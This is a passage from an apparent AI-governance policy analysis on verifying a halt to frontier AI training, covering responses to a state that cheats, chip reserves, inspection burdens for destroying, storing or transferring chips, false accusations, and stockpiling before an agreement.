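The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails once the honest side rebuilds. Deterrence works because someone has to decide to use a bomb, and a leader who expects retaliation has a reason not to. A superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would be no safer if another country built one too. If loss of control is the main danger, answering a cheat with more AI development creates a second dangerous project and leaves both sides less time for testing. The honest state would do better to stop the hidden cluster through sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force,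 none of which requires it to train a new model.

The answer is different if AI stays controllable and the danger is that the cheating state will use it to dominate everyone else. Then the honest state may well be safer with a comparable system of its own. Governments disagree about whether loss of control or domination is the greater danger, and in a crisis they might have only days to decide.

A threat to resume development could also deter cheating, because a government gains little from cheating if it expects to be overtaken. But a government that joined the halt out of fear of superintelligence would be threatening to do something it considers catastrophic, so its rival might not believe the threat.

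The honest state could also use the chips it kept to run finished models rather than train new ones. The models could defend its computer networks, or search satellite pictures and purchase records for the hidden cluster. At eight per copy, 10 million H100s could run 1.25 million copies of a large model. These tasks are a better reason to keep some chips than the prospect of a renewed race, though they would take far fewer than 10 million.

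Every additional chip speeds up training, so a rule that lets both sides keep all their chips favours the side with more. Nuclear weapons are different, because a country with a few dozen secure weapons can deter one with thousands. Both sides could instead keep chip reserves of equal size, about as large as the biggest cluster the other might plausibly hide. If that cluster had 100,000 H100s, a matching reserve could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 12 days, so its owner could also use it to cheat.

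### What inspectors must verify

Inspectors have to look for undeclared chips under every option. The table compares the work each option adds for the second state's 2 million declared H100s, and the consequences of one failure. The comparison for the transfer is based on the assumption that a safety organisation receives 100,000 of these chips.

| Option | What inspectors must verify | For how long | What one failure could cost |
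|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Every declared chip was real and is now in pieces | Until the last chip is gone | If 1% escape, 20,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days, and nobody has declared chips to answer with |
| Storage | All the chips are present and switched off | As long as the halt lasts | If the state seizes the store, it could restart within weeks and then complete the run in 14 hours; others would probably notice the seizure |
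| Restricted use | What the chips are computing | As long as the halt lasts | If 2% of one month's chip time goes to secret training, the run is complete and no chip is missing |
| Transfer | Who controls the recipient, who has remote access, and what the chips are computing | As long as the recipient has the chips | If a frontier developer gains access to all 100,000, it could complete the run in 12 days |

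Restricted use is harder to verify than storage or destruction because someone can break the rules without moving any chips. A transfer has the same problem and also requires monitoring the receiving organisation's finances, ownership and customers.

### False accusations

A search for hidden chips will also flag innocent sites. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 large electricity users, one of which is a hidden AI cluster. Their method recognises a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. These assumed rates would be good for a remote method. The inspectors would flag about 50 innocent sites, and any given flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the cluster.

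Honest analysts also make mistakes with records and pictures. A government that relied on Epoch AI's figures before the Oracle correction might have overestimated the number of chips with unknown owners by a million. Epoch AI also once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

A government might also accuse a rival of hiding chips without believing it, to get inspectors into the rival's military base or to justify leaving the agreement. The accused state can open the suspected site, but it can't prove that it has no chips elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets three-quarters of its executive council block an inspection request that they consider frivolous or abusive. An AI agreement could copy this rule, though it would not work in a council of only two rivals. *The Closing Window*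 suggests that satellite pictures, power analysis and supply records could partly replace full inspections of sensitive sites.

The accuser's choices depend partly on what it did with its own chips. If it stored them, a false alarm might lead it to restart them and begin the race that the halt was meant to prevent. If it destroyed them, it doesn't have that option, so it may feel more pressure to attack the suspected site. A mistaken belief in hidden weapons helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

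### Stockpiling before an agreement starts

*The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a prohibition may stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored AI capacity. They could easily do so while negotiations dragged on, since a stockpile of 100,000 H100-equivalents is only a little over 1% of one quarter's estimated output in autumn 2026. Factories could make about 10 million more in just the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for moving clusters into declared sites.

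Announcing that declared chips will be destroyed may lead owners to hide more chips. An owner who hides 100,000 H100s gives up about $2.2 billion a year in rental income if the agreement would have let them keep serving customers, but only the government's compensation if the chips would have been destroyed. Generous compensation would therefore give owners less reason to hide chips.

The cut-off date for compensation should come before the talks become public, and manufacturers should preserve their sales records from then on. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments start even earlier by identifying existing stockpiles and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power through the cloud instead of buying chips. A short amnesty for late declarations could also help, since a new government or manager might discover chips that a predecessor had hidden. But if amnesties were repeated,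 owners would learn to wait for the next one.

If inspectors can control new production, hidden stocks can't grow after the halt begins. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would then need to search successfully only once, for the chips that existed at the start. Hidden clusters would also lose chips to breakdowns and have no lawful source of replacements. But better algorithms could easily outweigh those losses, as with stored chips.
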